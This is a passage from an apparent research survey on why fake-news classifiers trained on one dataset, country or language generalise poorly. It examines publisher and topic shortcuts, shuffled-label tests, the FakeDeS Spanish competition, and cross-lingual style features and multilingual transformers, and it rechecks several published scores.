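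Recognising Reuters cannot be the whole explanation. Verma also trained classifiers on the political news in ISOT and tested them on its world news. The fake articles in the two sets came from different subject categories, but the reliable articles all came from Reuters, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise the agency should have labelled the Reuters articles reliable. The linear classifier mostly did. Its F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, but much of the drop was due to a lower share of fake articles in the test set. With the original share restored, its F1 was 0.9427. The F1 of DistilBERT, a small transformer, fell from 0.9993 on the article split to 0.2592. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 77% of the Reuters world news as fake. It seems to have learned something narrower than the agency's style, perhaps how Reuters writes about American politics. Ordinary validation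 did not reveal this problem, since DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects.

### Collections with more publishers

A single agency supplies half of ISOT. Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, used a more varied collection of 103,219 pages from 223 American publishers. The journalists' site PolitiFact had listed 205 of the publishers as fake or impostor sites, and the other 18 were outlets that the public trusted in a Pew Research Center survey. He compared two general-purpose classifiers with two he had designed to avoid learning publishers.

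| Classifier | Article split | Publisher split |
|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 99.1% | 70.8% |
| BERT | 99.8% | 79.6% |
| Style features | 92.7% | 81.0% |
| Neural network that averages over sentences | 89.9% | 82.5% |

The classifier that scored lowest on familiar publishers scored highest on new ones. BERT scored highest on the article split but did worse than both of Przybyła's classifiers on new publishers. His style-based classifier used sequences of parts of speech (such as a noun followed by a verb) instead of words, along with counts from dictionaries of word categories. His neural network scored each sentence separately and averaged the results, so that one sentence naming the outlet could not determine the article's score. When he held out whole topics instead of publishers, no classifier lost more than about one point.

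Even the style features lost nearly 12 points on new publishers. Przybyła suspected that they had captured the styles of individual outlets, or boilerplate that his text extraction had failed to remove, such as requests to share or comment. These requests have recognisable sequences of parts of speech, so style features can detect them even without their words. The publisher-split scores also rest on only 18 reliable outlets, with three or four in each of the five test sets.

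Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, compiled about 4,100 words and phrases that refer to news sites, such as "Daily Dot" and "CNNPolitics", and deleted them from every article before training. They then tested five published classifiers. One of the three that used only text, a neural network fed with word and phrase counts, had an ROC AUC of 0.97 when NELA-GT-2018 was split by article and 0.72 when a tenth of the publishers were new to it. Bozarth and Budak suggest that the remaining words still identified publishers. For example, *The New York Times* by custom calls the president "Mr." Deleting names was therefore not enough, but the experiment doesn't show how much the names contributed, because Bozarth and Budak give no results with the names left in.

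These experiments don't show whether a classifier that uses house style also responds to falsehood. Xiao and Mayer tested this with the ISOT-trained network. They took 100 articles each from Reuters and *The New York Times* in May 2023 and altered the facts in half of them by negating verbs and changing names and statistics, while keeping the style and tone the same. The classifier's accuracy was 0.507 for Reuters and 0.492 for *The New York Times*, about the same as random guessing. This is strong evidence that it did not respond to the facts, at least for falsehoods inserted into professional prose.

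The error breakdown is less convincing. It shows the classifier rejecting every unaltered Reuters article in the half-altered set, but the classifier accepted about 73 of the original 100 Reuters articles. If half of those 100 went unaltered into the second set, the two figures cannot both be right for the same classifier.

### What shuffled labels reveal

Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on NELA-GT-2018 with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, so guessing would be right half the time. They first compared an article split with a publisher split, which they repeated five times. Then they returned to the article split and randomly shuffled the ratings among the publishers.

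| Classifier and input | Article split | Publisher split (± standard deviation) | Article split, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headline | 77.45% | 67.18 ± 4.13% | 66.29% |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.22% | 70.40 ± 4.28% | 74.37% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.94% | 80.36 ± 11.91% | 95.04% |

After the shuffle, a respected broadcaster might count as unreliable and a conspiracy website as reliable. All articles from one publisher still share a label, but the label is arbitrary. A classifier can then do well on new articles only if it recognises their publisher and has memorised its label. RoBERTa, given the full articles, was right 95.04% of the time, less than two points below its score with the true ratings.

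Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were "bypassing the real task" and memorising publishers. The test with shuffled ratings proves that RoBERTa can do this, and that a score of 97% on an article split is not evidence of anything more. It does not prove that RoBERTa only memorises when the ratings are real, because shuffling removes every other option. Given real ratings, RoBERTa could also use features that many unreliable publishers share, and it might reach a similar score that way.

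Two other results in the table suggest that it did learn some of these common features. A classifier that had only memorised publishers would have to guess on articles from new ones and should score about 50%, but RoBERTa scored 80.36%. On headlines alone, both classifiers scored about 11 points higher with real ratings than with shuffled ones, so publishers with the same real rating must resemble each other in some way that makes the labels easier to learn. With full articles the gap almost disappears, probably because both scores are close to the maximum. These publishers could still share subjects or politics rather than reliability. Verhoeven and colleagues later tested publisher identification directly on 488 publishers.

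RoBERTa's accuracy also varied widely across the five publisher splits, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points. It was right more than 90% of the time in the best split and less than 60% in the worst. Labeling each publisher by a vote across all its articles raised average accuracy to 85.14%, but always choosing the class with more publishers would have been right 69.29% of the time. Voting was less accurate for publishers with fewer than 100 articles, and new websites usually have fewer than that.

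### Similarity between publishers

Zhou and colleagues suspected that results varied so much because some test publishers happened to resemble training publishers and others did not. For each test publisher they calculated

similarity ratio = distance to the nearest training publisher with the opposite label ÷ distance to the nearest training publisher with the same label

A ratio above 1 means that the closest publisher in the training set has the same label. Distance between publishers was measured in four ways, all using the list of numbers that RoBERTa computes for each article just before it assigns a label. The analysis excludes publishers with fewer than 100 articles.

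Measured by straight-line distance, the ratio averaged 11.59 for the ten test publishers on which RoBERTa was most accurate and 5.79 for the ten on which it was least accurate. On the other three measures, the first group's average was about 1.9 to 2.5 times the second's. This is consistent with the idea that a classifier does well on a new publisher when its training data included a similar one with the same label. If so, a foreign broadsheet that reads like a broadsheet at home would be easier to classify than one with unfamiliar conventions.

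But this finding partly follows from the method. RoBERTa assigns labels from the same numbers that Zhou and colleagues used to measure distance. If it labels a publisher's articles correctly, their numbers must already fall on the same side of its decision boundary as those of training publishers with that label. A measure of similarity that did not come from the trained classifier, such as word frequencies, would have been a fairer test. Even the ten worst publishers had average ratios far above 1, which is odd because the publishers closest to them should often have had the wrong label. A few very large ratios may have distorted the averages.

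### Articles from a later year

Publishers also cover the same events. Over two days in October 2018, more than 60 publishers in the collection ran over 100 articles about the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. A classifier that memorised the event from one article might use it to label another. To test this, Zhou and colleagues ran classifiers trained on 2018 news on articles from each month of 2019. Accuracy did not clearly decline in later months. They suggest that the classifiers do not memorise events, or that the same events appear under both labels and so do not help predict either. They warn that a longer gap between training and testing, or an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic, might have a larger effect.

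Verma's results for ISOT are similar. When tested on the most recent articles, the linear classifier performed almost as well as on an article split. House style changes slowly, so a classifier that depends on it can pass a test on next year's news and still fail on a new publisher. A good result on later articles is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work in another country.

### Celebrity names in FakeNewsNet

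Labelling articles individually avoids copied ratings, but it can introduce other shortcuts. FakeNewsNet contains articles that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop assessed one by one. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on its headlines and looked at the words with the largest coefficients. For unreliable articles, these were mostly celebrity names, including "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", along with "trump". For reliable articles, they were words such as "season", "awards", "at" and "the". The logistic regression was about 78% accurate, and a BERT-based model that also used the article text reached only 81%.

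The names predict the label because of how the fact-checkers chose what to check. Most of the unreliable articles have sensational headlines about celebrities, while the reliable ones cover a wider range of subjects. A classifier trained on this collection learns to associate headlines about Brad Pitt with unreliable articles. In a country whose gossip magazines write about other people, it would lose that cue and might still flag accurate reports about Pitt.

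Some individual labels also look wrong. One article collected celebrities' reactions to a truck attack in New York and showed their tweets, but it is labeled "unreliable". FakeNewsNet used Google searches to find the original articles, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the searches sometimes returned the wrong article.

### Reversing a shortcut

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic recent study of shortcuts. The team tested seven classifiers on 14 existing collections of news, rumours and other misinformation, plus two new ones made by turning quiz-style questions and answers into true and false statements. They examined four shortcuts that occur naturally in such data: sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

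For each shortcut, they arranged the data so that the link between cue and label differed between training and testing. In the training set, for example, most misinformation might be negative in tone and most real news positive, with the pairing reversed in the test set. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on a random sample of equal size. The averages below are calculated from their results for DeBERTa on each collection. (The sentiment row leaves out one collection for which no relative change could be calculated.)

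| Shortcut | Random training sample | Cue reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81% | 57% |
| Style | 82% | 73% |
| Topic | 82% | 73% |
| Perplexity | 81% | 54% |

The effects varied widely around the averages. Reversing perplexity cut accuracy on GossipCop articles from 79.1% to 25.6%, but reversing topic on the same collection lowered it by only about three points. In a few cases accuracy rose, in one collection from 71.4% to 92.9%. Those figures match 10 and then 13 correct answers out of 14, so some of the test sets may have been tiny. Accuracy on two collections from the data-sharing site Kaggle barely changed under any of the four reversals, possibly because a stronger cue, such as the publisher, predicted the label there and stayed the same.

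In a second set of tests, Wan and colleagues created the shortcuts themselves. They had the language model Llama 3 rewrite the articles, either in general terms or with a specified sentiment, tone, choice of words, author's age or author's gender. The drops were far larger. DeBERTa averaged 80.2% on the original data, 19.2% when sentiment was the reversed cue and 6.4% when it was simple or complex wording. Scores so far below 50% mean that the classifier was following the cue, so it was usually wrong when the cue was reversed. Training on the sentiment rewrites also made DeBERTa better at recognising sentiment in two unrelated tests, which is direct evidence that it had learned to detect sentiment. Scores fell by only about six points when the cue was age or gender, but human annotators could hardly detect those attributes in the rewritten texts, so the classifiers had little to learn from.

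These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for another country. When a cue is missing abroad, the classifier is left guessing, as in the dateline example, where accuracy fell to 52.5%. For accuracy to approach zero, the cue would have to indicate the opposite label, and it is hard to think of a country where reliable newspapers have the habits of unreliable websites and vice versa. Many of the collections also consist of tweets or single statements rather than news articles. The experiments did not include publishers' names or datelines, or split the data by publisher, so they show how readily classifiers pick up shortcuts in general but not how much the publisher contributes.

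## Topics, people and events that differ between countries

Even a classifier that does not rely on publishers' names or house styles can fail in another country, because the news there covers different politicians, scandals and celebrities, and a different mix of topics. Wan and colleagues found that classifiers can also use topic as a shortcut.

### How a name becomes evidence

A simple version of naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, gives each word a weight:

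weight = ln(share of unreliable training articles containing the word ÷ share of reliable training articles containing it)

The classifier adds up the weights of the words in an article, and a positive total counts towards "unreliable". Logistic regression fits all its coefficients at once, but it too usually weights a word towards the class in which that word is more common.

As an invented example, suppose a presidential candidate's name appears in 30% of unreliable articles and 10% of reliable ones. The classifier gives the name a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, which triples the odds that an article is unreliable. If the two classes are the same size, an article that names her has a 75% chance of being unreliable. Suppose also that "ballots" doubles the odds and "fraud" multiplies them by 2.5. The classifier then gives an article with all three words odds of 15 to 1, or a probability of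 about 94%, even if the article accurately reports that a judge dismissed a fraud claim. It makes some of these mistakes in the region it was trained on too, but the words help on average there because they are more common in unreliable articles.

In a second country, the candidate is foreign news. Large newsrooms with correspondents cover her more than small websites do, and her name appears in 5% of reliable articles and 2% of unreliable ones. An article that names her there has a 29% chance of being unreliable, but the classifier still weights her name as if the chance were 75%. This can happen even when both countries use exactly the same rule for labelling articles.

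The classifier may have no weights for the names of politicians whom the second country's unreliable websites attack. If it has no weights for most of the words that distinguish unreliable articles there, its score depends on a constant and the general vocabulary it recognises, and it may give nearly every article the same label. This may partly explain why Mandava and colleagues' network, trained on Indian news, labelled nearly everything in ISOT real.

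TF-IDF gives extra weight to rare words, which can make the problem worse. Suppose "Bolsonaro" appears in only ten American training articles, eight of them from conspiracy websites. In English-language news from Brazil during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, the name could easily have appeared in a third of all articles, and the coefficient learned from those ten American articles would have affected how each of them was classified. Most implementations of logistic regression penalise large coefficients, which limits the damage. Replacing names with placeholders before training removes this cue, but not the topic words around it.

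### What false news is about in different countries

Edda Humprecht's *Where "fake news" flourishes* (2018) compares false stories from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Austria. The American and British stories were more often partisan and frequently attacked politicians. In Germany and Austria, sensationalist stories were the most common, and immigrants were the most frequent target. Nieman Lab's *Is your fake news about immigrants or politicians?* (2018) adds that the German-language stories often dealt with the consequences of the refugee crisis. A classifier trained on Austrian news from that period might therefore have learned to treat the word "refugees" as a sign of unreliability, while one trained on American news might have learned to treat candidates' names that way.

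But Humprecht also found that the topics of false stories closely followed each country's news agenda. If reliable outlets and hoax websites both write about refugees, the word does little to help a classifier separate them, even if refugees get far more coverage in one country than in another. A topic is a stronger cue the more unevenly it is spread between reliable and unreliable news, and that also seems to vary by country. Scimex's *The spread of misinformation varies by topic and by country* summarises a study that rated news sources with NewsGuard scores. Italy had the lowest proportion of questionable news in retweets about the coronavirus, but the highest percentage of people who consumed only questionable sources on Brexit. These are different measures, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a weight for "Brexit" learned elsewhere could be badly wrong in Italy.

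Counts by topic are available for two news agencies that check viral claims. *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* sorts 183 debunked stories from dpa, the German agency, and 319 from Reuters:

| Topic of the false story | dpa | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic politics | 16.4% | 1.3% |
| Economy | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Society and culture wars | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Science, technology and environment | 5.5% | 5.3% |
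| Health | 17.5% | 20.4% |
| International affairs | 35.5% | 47.6% |
| Human interest | 15.8% | 7.8% |

Health and science have similar shares at Reuters and dpa, but domestic politics is about 13 times as common at dpa. Some of that gap must come from the agencies' different customers, since Reuters sells worldwide and has less reason than dpa to check a rumour about a German minister.

In *From exported lies to verified truths*, Cazzamatta (2026) classified 3,151 fact-checks published in 2022 in four European and four Latin American countries. Domestic issues accounted for 47% and content that crossed borders for 53%. The shared topics included vaccines, COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and smears against internationally known figures. This overlap may help a classifier trained in one country and used in another, although countries can share a topic and still have different false claims about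 it.

Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, measured the overlap between individual claims. They collected 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages, converted each claim into numbers with the multilingual model LaBSE, and grouped claims whose numbers were close enough. Only 11.7% of claims had been checked more than once, and 33% of those appeared in more than one language, so about 4% of all claims crossed a language boundary. Claims changed more when they moved between languages than when they stayed in one. The analysis covers March 2020 to March 2022, when the whole world was worried about COVID-19, so the overlap may be smaller in ordinary times. The analysis is less informative about countries that share a language, because a hoax can pass from Mexico to Colombia without translation.

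All of these studies except the one of Italian readers count what fact-checkers chose to check. Quelle and colleagues warn that fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have already gone viral, and that some regions have far fewer fact-checkers than others. *All The (Fake) News That's Fit to Share?* avoids these problems by using items that Facebook users in 24 countries had reported as false. It measures traits such as conflict, negativity and closeness to the audience, and reports strong differences between individual countries. User reports are also biased, since people report true stories they dislike.

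The kind of falsehood may affect a classifier's performance as much as the topic. Cazzamatta (2024), in *Global misinformation trends*, found that invented, manipulated or decontextualised content was more prominent in Latin America, while European countries had more cherry-picked and exaggerated information. An exaggerated report on vaccine side effects uses much the same words as an accurate one, so a word-based classifier trained on invented stories would probably be worse at detecting it.

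### From Mexico to the rest of the Spanish-speaking world

The best-documented test of moving a classifier from one country's news to another's is FakeDeS 2021, a competition in detecting fake news in Spanish. The organisers published labelled training articles, and 21 teams submitted predictions for a test set with hidden labels. *Overview of FakeDeS at IberLEF 2021* (Gómez-Adorno, Posadas-Durán and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set of 971 articles in Mexican Spanish, 491 true and 480 fake. The articles dated from January to July 2018, the months of Mexico's presidential campaign, and a third of them were about politics. Where possible, the organisers collected true and fake articles in pairs about the same event.

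The test set contained 572 items from November 2020 to March 2021, half of them fake. The organisers gathered them with help from fact-checking sites in Mexico, Spain, Argentina, Colombia and Ecuador, and from the news agency AFP's Spanish-language service. The sources covered 13 countries besides Mexico. About 41% of the items were about COVID-19, which did not exist when the training articles were written.

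The organisers ranked teams by F1 for the fake class. Because each class has exactly 286 items, the published scores are enough to work out how many items of each class a system flagged:

| System | Fakes flagged (of 286) | True items flagged (of 286) | F1, fake class | Macro F1, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDUFS_DM (BERT with a "sample memory") | 220 | 68 | 0.7666 | 0.7657 |
| Haha (TF-IDF, several classifiers combined) | 217 | 72 | 0.7548 | 0.7535 |
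| Baseline: Spanish BERT | 205 | 69 | 0.7321 | 0.7376 |
| Baseline: word counts with an SVM | 201 | 70 | 0.7217 | 0.7288 |
| CiTIUS-NLP (BERT with hand-written rules) | 258 | 183 | 0.7098 | 0.6019 |
| Sdamian (method not described) | 157 | 37 | 0.6542 | 0.7021 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, but the overview's macro F1 column repeats the fake-class score. ODESIA's *Fake news detection*, a leaderboard page, has the same mistake and lists the winner's macro F1 as 0.7666. The error is tiny for the winner but large further down the ranking. CiTIUS-NLP finished sixth although it labelled 183 of the 286 true items as fake, and Sdamian finished well below it with far fewer errors overall. A program that called everything fake would have scored 0.667 on the official measure, and eight of the 21 teams scored lower.

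The winning system fed the beginning and end of each article to BERT and compared the result with a stored random sample of other articles. It beat the organisers' word-count SVM by only 4.5 points, and 17 teams did worse than the SVM. One of those teams tested whether vocabulary alone could separate true from fake news, and concluded that it could not after its random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers scored 0.5835. The SVM scored higher using only word counts, so the team's result probably had more to do with its choice of classifiers than with vocabulary.

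### Comparison with the 2020 competition

A year earlier, the same 971 articles had provided both the training and test data. *Overview of MEX-A3T at IberLEF 2020* (Aragón, Jarquín-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) describes a split into 676 training articles and 295 test articles, all from Mexico and all from 2018. The best system reached a macro F1 of 0.8566, according to ODESIA. This appears to be the average of the two classes' F1 scores, since the organisers calculated macro F1 that way for that year's other task, detecting aggressive tweets. The best macro F1 in 2021 was 0.7657, about nine points lower.

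The fall is probably real, but it doesn't measure how much a change of country lowers performance. The 2020 test articles came from the same collection as the training articles, so that test was close to an article split. The 2021 items came mostly from other publishers. The 2020 winner, which combined word sequences, character sequences and a Spanish BERT, does not appear in the 2021 results, so no system has a score on both tests. The 2021 teams also had 44% more training data, which should have helped them.

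The labelling rule also changed. In the 2018 collection, an article was labelled fake if reliable sites contradicted it, or if the organisers found no evidence for it beyond the site that published it. In the 2021 test set, an item was labelled fake only if a fact-checking site had judged it fake. An obscure local story that nobody else reported could be labelled fake under the first rule but would never have entered the second set.

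### COVID-19 as an unseen topic

Gómez-Adorno and colleagues published scores for each topic and concluded that performance did not seem to depend on whether a topic had been in the training data. Three topics had enough items to be worth comparing. (The average covers all 21 teams and the three baselines.)

| | COVID-19 | Politics | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data? | No | Yes | Yes |
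| Test items | 237 | 107 | 195 |
| Average F1, fake class | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| F1 if everything is called fake | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Winning system | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Word counts | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Social media posts among the fakes | 59 of 119 | 17 of 54 | 10 of 96 |

The averages are nearly useless as evidence, because a program that called everything fake would score about the same. A system could score 0.66 on COVID-19 without having learned anything that carries over to it. The stronger systems' results are more informative and support the organisers' conclusion. The top four teams averaged 0.76 on COVID-19 and 0.74 on both politics and society. Word counts scored five points lower on COVID-19 than on politics, but no lower than on society.

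The last row of the table is a bigger problem. The test set included 90 posts, mainly from Facebook and WhatsApp, all labelled fake, while the training data contained only news articles. Posts are usually shorter and less formal than newspaper reports, so a classifier could label them fake from length and style alone. Half of the COVID-19 fakes were posts, compared with a tenth of the society fakes. A program that recognised every post and guessed at random on everything else would be right about 62% of the time on COVID-19 and 53% on society. That advantage could hide a drop in accuracy on the new topic. It is unknown whether the classifiers did treat posts as fake, though CiTIUS-NLP used text length as one of its cues. Scoring the systems again without the 90 posts would largely settle whether the posts hid such a drop.

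The comparison also depends on politics being a familiar topic. The training articles were about Mexican politics in the first half of 2018. The test items included political stories from many other countries, more than two years later, with different presidents and scandals. The vocabulary of an Argentine political story from 2021 may have differed from the training articles almost as much as that of a story about vaccines. Similar scores on the two topics could mean that unfamiliar words had lowered both.

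Country, topic and year all changed at once, and the organisers gave no scores by country. They could have partly separated these effects with their own data. Scores on Mexican items about politics and society would have shown the effect of two more years, and scores on items about the same subjects from Spain or Colombia would have added the effect of country. Verhoeven and colleagues later tested topic and COVID-19 splits separately on their own benchmark.

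The new topic may also have reduced performance so little because the training articles came in pairs about the same events, which spread topics almost evenly between the two classes. Choosing the more common label for each training article's topic would have been right 54% of the time, so the classifiers had little chance to learn to associate politics or entertainment with fake news. Classifiers do learn such associations from FakeNewsNet, where celebrity names are concentrated in one class, and may learn them from collections labelled by publisher. The small loss in FakeDeS is therefore weak evidence about how classifiers trained on those datasets would handle a new topic.

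Pairing can also lead classifiers to label true articles as fake, because an article debunking a rumour has to repeat it and so shares much of its vocabulary with the fake version. Only two test items were misclassified by all 21 teams. Both were true newspaper reports debunking false stories, one about a mysterious blackout at the Vatican and the other about an employee's revenge on her boss.

### Leaving out one topic at a time

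An earlier experiment varied the topic but not the country. For *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017), Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues collected 240 short excerpts from mainstream, mostly American news, 40 on each of six topics. They paid 240 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to write a fake version of one excerpt each. The writers had to imitate journalistic style, stay on topic and keep the names from the original.

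The researchers trained an SVM on five topics and tested it on the sixth. They tried readability measures, then word categories from a program called LIWC (which counts, for example, pronouns and emotion words), then all their features together, including single words and word pairs. The last row shows accuracy when they split the texts into five parts without holding out a topic.

| Topic left out | Readability | LIWC | All features |
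|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 90% | 62% | 80% |
| Education | 84% | 68% | 84% |
| Business | 53% | 76% | 85% |
| Sports | 51% | 73% | 81% |
| Politics | 91% | 73% | 75% |
| Entertainment | 61% | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 72% | 70% | 80% |
| No topic left out | 78% | 70% | 74% |

With all features, the classifier did *better* on topics it had never seen, by six points on average. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues do not comment on this strange result, but the paired texts are a likely cause. Each text had a partner with the same names and subject but the opposite label. If the researchers divided the texts at random when they ignored topic, a test text's partner would have been in the training set about 80% of the time, and any word the two shared would have pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer. Leaving out a whole topic keeps both partners in the test set and removes the problem. This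 problem would also explain why single words and word pairs did so badly on their own, at 62%. The same thing may have happened in the 2020 Mexican competition if the organisers separated paired texts. In that case the score of 0.8566 was too low, and the true fall to 2021 was more than nine points.

Readability features performed best when the training data covered all topics, but were the least dependable when one was missing. They were right about nine times in ten when the missing topic was politics or technology, but little better than guessing when it was business or sports. The published scores imply that they correctly identified only about three of the 40 genuine business reports. An average over topics can hide a failure like this, but it would soon be obvious in a country whose press carries a lot of business news.

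These results provide little evidence about names, because the writers had kept them, so each name appeared in both classes. For topics, the results agree with Przybyła's later test on a much larger American collection, where holding out whole topics barely reduced performance. Each experiment used a single collection, in which the fakes for every topic had the same kind of origin.

Accuracy fell sharply when Pérez-Rosas and colleagues also changed the collection, using a second set of 100 genuine and 100 fake celebrity stories from magazines and gossip websites. When trained on the crowdsourced texts, the SVM with all features was 74% accurate on those texts but 51% accurate on the celebrity stories, where it caught only about four of the 100 fakes. When trained on the celebrity stories, it was 73% accurate on those stories but 56% accurate on the crowdsourced texts. The researchers suggest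 that different kinds of deception leave different traces in language. Length may also be a reason. The crowdsourced texts averaged about 135 words, while the fake celebrity stories averaged 399 and the genuine ones 709, and several of the readability measures are simple counts of characters, words or paragraphs. The LIWC features are mostly proportions, which depend less on length, and they did better across collections, with 61% accuracy in the first direction and 60% in the second.

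## Writing style and transfer between languages

A classifier trained on the words of English articles recognises little in a Portuguese article beyond names and numbers, so it needs something other than vocabulary that works in both languages. Researchers have tried measuring properties of writing that exist in most languages, such as sentence length. They have also tried translating the articles, or using transformers already trained on text in about a hundred languages.

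### Political news from Brazil and the United States

Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2018), in *An Exploration of Unreliable News Classification in Brazil and The U.S*, used style features on political articles published between 15 February and 15 March 2018:

| | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4,698 articles, 9 publishers | 1,997 articles, 6 publishers |
| Unreliable | 755 articles, 7 publishers | 794 articles, 6 publishers |
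| Satire | 58 articles, 3 publishers | 50 articles, 4 publishers |
| Total | 5,511 articles | 2,841 articles |

The researchers counted a publisher as unreliable if a fact-checking site (Snopes for American publishers, Aos Fatos for Brazilian ones) had found that it published at least one maliciously false article. They then gave every article its publisher's label.

The researchers built roughly equivalent features in the two languages. These measured complexity (such as readability and length), punctuation and capital letters, parts of speech, and words linked to psychological states such as anger or certainty. They calculated each feature separately for the headline and the body. For the classifier, they kept features whose averages in the two classes differed significantly, with an effect size of at least 0.5. The effect size was Cohen's d:

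d = (average in one class − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation within the classes

A d of 0.5 is a modest difference. If a feature follows a bell curve in each class, a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies only about 60% of articles correctly. A linear SVM can do better by taking a weighted sum of many such features.

The SVM separated reliable from unreliable Brazilian articles with 85% accuracy using 60 features, and American articles with 72% accuracy using 49. It reached 70% on both countries' articles together, using only the 18 features that were among the strongest for each country. The researchers balanced the classes by repeating articles from the smaller one, so guessing would score 50%.

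Gruppi and colleagues do not describe how they set test articles aside. If they split the data by article, the SVM could have learned the publishers' house styles. The two groups of reliable publishers also overlap. Reuters is in both, and the Brazilian group includes the local editions of the BBC and *El País*. A purely Brazilian selection might have looked less like the American press.

### How universal the shared features are

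The study concludes that complexity and punctuation features are universal to a degree. The 70% score is weaker support for this than it seems, because the researchers did not train a classifier on one country's articles and test it on the other's. They also used labels from both countries to choose the 18 shared features, which would be impossible for someone who had labelled American articles but only unlabelled Brazilian ones.

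The pooled SVM may also have benefited from telling the languages apart, which it could easily have done from counts of pronouns or long words. About 51% of the unreliable articles were American, but only 30% of the reliable ones were. If the researchers balanced the classes after pooling the countries, labeling every English article unreliable and every Portuguese article reliable would have been right 61% of the time. Separate classifiers for the two countries would have averaged about 80% on the same mixture, so sharing features and weights seems to have lowered accuracy by about ten points.

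The agreement scores test universality more directly. For each feature, Gruppi and colleagues ranked the classes in each country by their average values, treating differences with a d below 0.2 as ties. They describe the score as Kendall's tau, which adds 1 for each comparison that comes out the same way in both countries, subtracts 1 for each that doesn't, and divides by the number of comparisons. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

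For unreliable versus reliable articles, the paper reports 0.9 for complexity, 0.58 for punctuation and similar style features, and 0.11 for parts of speech. But a count of the published rankings shows that these numbers are the shares of features with the same order in both countries. The last column below gives the score the paper's method describes, counting a tie in one country as 0.

| Features | Same order | Opposite order | Tie in one country | Published score | Recalculated score |
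|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (10) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Punctuation and similar (12) | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Parts of speech (9) | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.11 | −0.67 |

The correction matters most for parts of speech. A score of 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1, suggests that the patterns in the two countries are almost unrelated. In fact, seven of the nine features show opposite patterns. Unreliable news stories used more pronouns, articles and auxiliary verbs than reliable ones in Brazil, and fewer in the United States. An American classifier that relied on these features would do worse than random guessing on Brazilian news.

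The high score for complexity also reflects fewer separate findings than its ten features suggest. Five of the features are words per sentence and four readability indexes for the body of the article, all of which depend on sentence length. Three more reflect the length of the headline, including the variety of its words, which tends to fall as a text gets longer. The similarity between the two countries is therefore that unreliable articles are shorter and have longer sentences and headlines.

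### Sentence length and readability

Gruppi and colleagues write that unreliable articles use simpler language in both countries. Their own rankings show the reverse on all four readability indexes for the body text. One of these is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

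An unreliable article can have simpler words than a reliable one and still get a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade if its sentences are longer. For example, a reliable article that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word has a grade of 11.1. An unreliable article that averages 28 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of 13.0, because the longer sentences add 3.1 and the shorter words subtract only 1.2. The researchers may have meant this, but their rankings include no separate measure of word difficulty in the body text. They also say that higher scores on all the indexes mean harder text, but a higher Flesch reading ease score means easier text.

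The long sentences may come from how software splits the text rather than from how it was written. Software usually finds the end of a sentence by looking for a full stop. If a website's captions, list items and subheadings have none, the software may join them to the next sentence. A feature meant to measure style would then partly measure page layout.

A classifier may fail to transfer even when reliable and unreliable articles differ in the same direction in both countries, because the same threshold may not work in both. Portuguese words tend to have more syllables than English ones. If they average 0.3 more, every Brazilian article's grade rises by about 3.5, which is more than the gap of 1.9 in the example. An American classifier that flags articles above grade 12 would then flag both the unreliable Brazilian article and the reliable one, at 14.6. Subtracting each country's average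 grade from its articles' grades would fix this without Brazilian labels, but it would work less well if the countries had very different shares of unreliable articles.

Style features also transfer poorly within English. Horne and colleagues saw this with NELA features in the US–UK experiment. In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer trained classifiers on four English collections and found that performance fell by 20% when the test articles came from a different collection. A change of language would probably add to these losses.

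### Multilingual transformers

Multilingual transformers such as mBERT, XLM-R and mDeBERTa learn from unlabelled text in about a hundred languages. Each model uses one vocabulary of word pieces and one set of parameters for all its languages, and sentences with similar meanings often get similar representations even when their languages differ. Researchers can fine-tune such a model on labelled English text and apply it to Turkish without any Turkish labels, which is called zero-shot transfer. This addresses the difference in vocabulary, but a model that has learned to associate a topic with unreliable news can make the same association in the new language.

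Ozcelik, Yenicesu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Misinformation Detection*, tested all three models in five languages. They used social media posts labelled true or false, not news articles. They report transfer as a "recovery ratio", the F1 of a model trained on another language divided by the F1 of one trained on the test language. The transfer scores below, for mDeBERTa, are this ratio multiplied by the F1 of the model trained on the test language. Each F1 is an average over the two classes, weighted by their sizes. The last column shows the score from giving every post the test set's more common label.

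| Trained on → tested on | F1 in the training language | F1 of a model trained on the test language | Transfer F1 | One label for every post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Turkish | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Turkish → English | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
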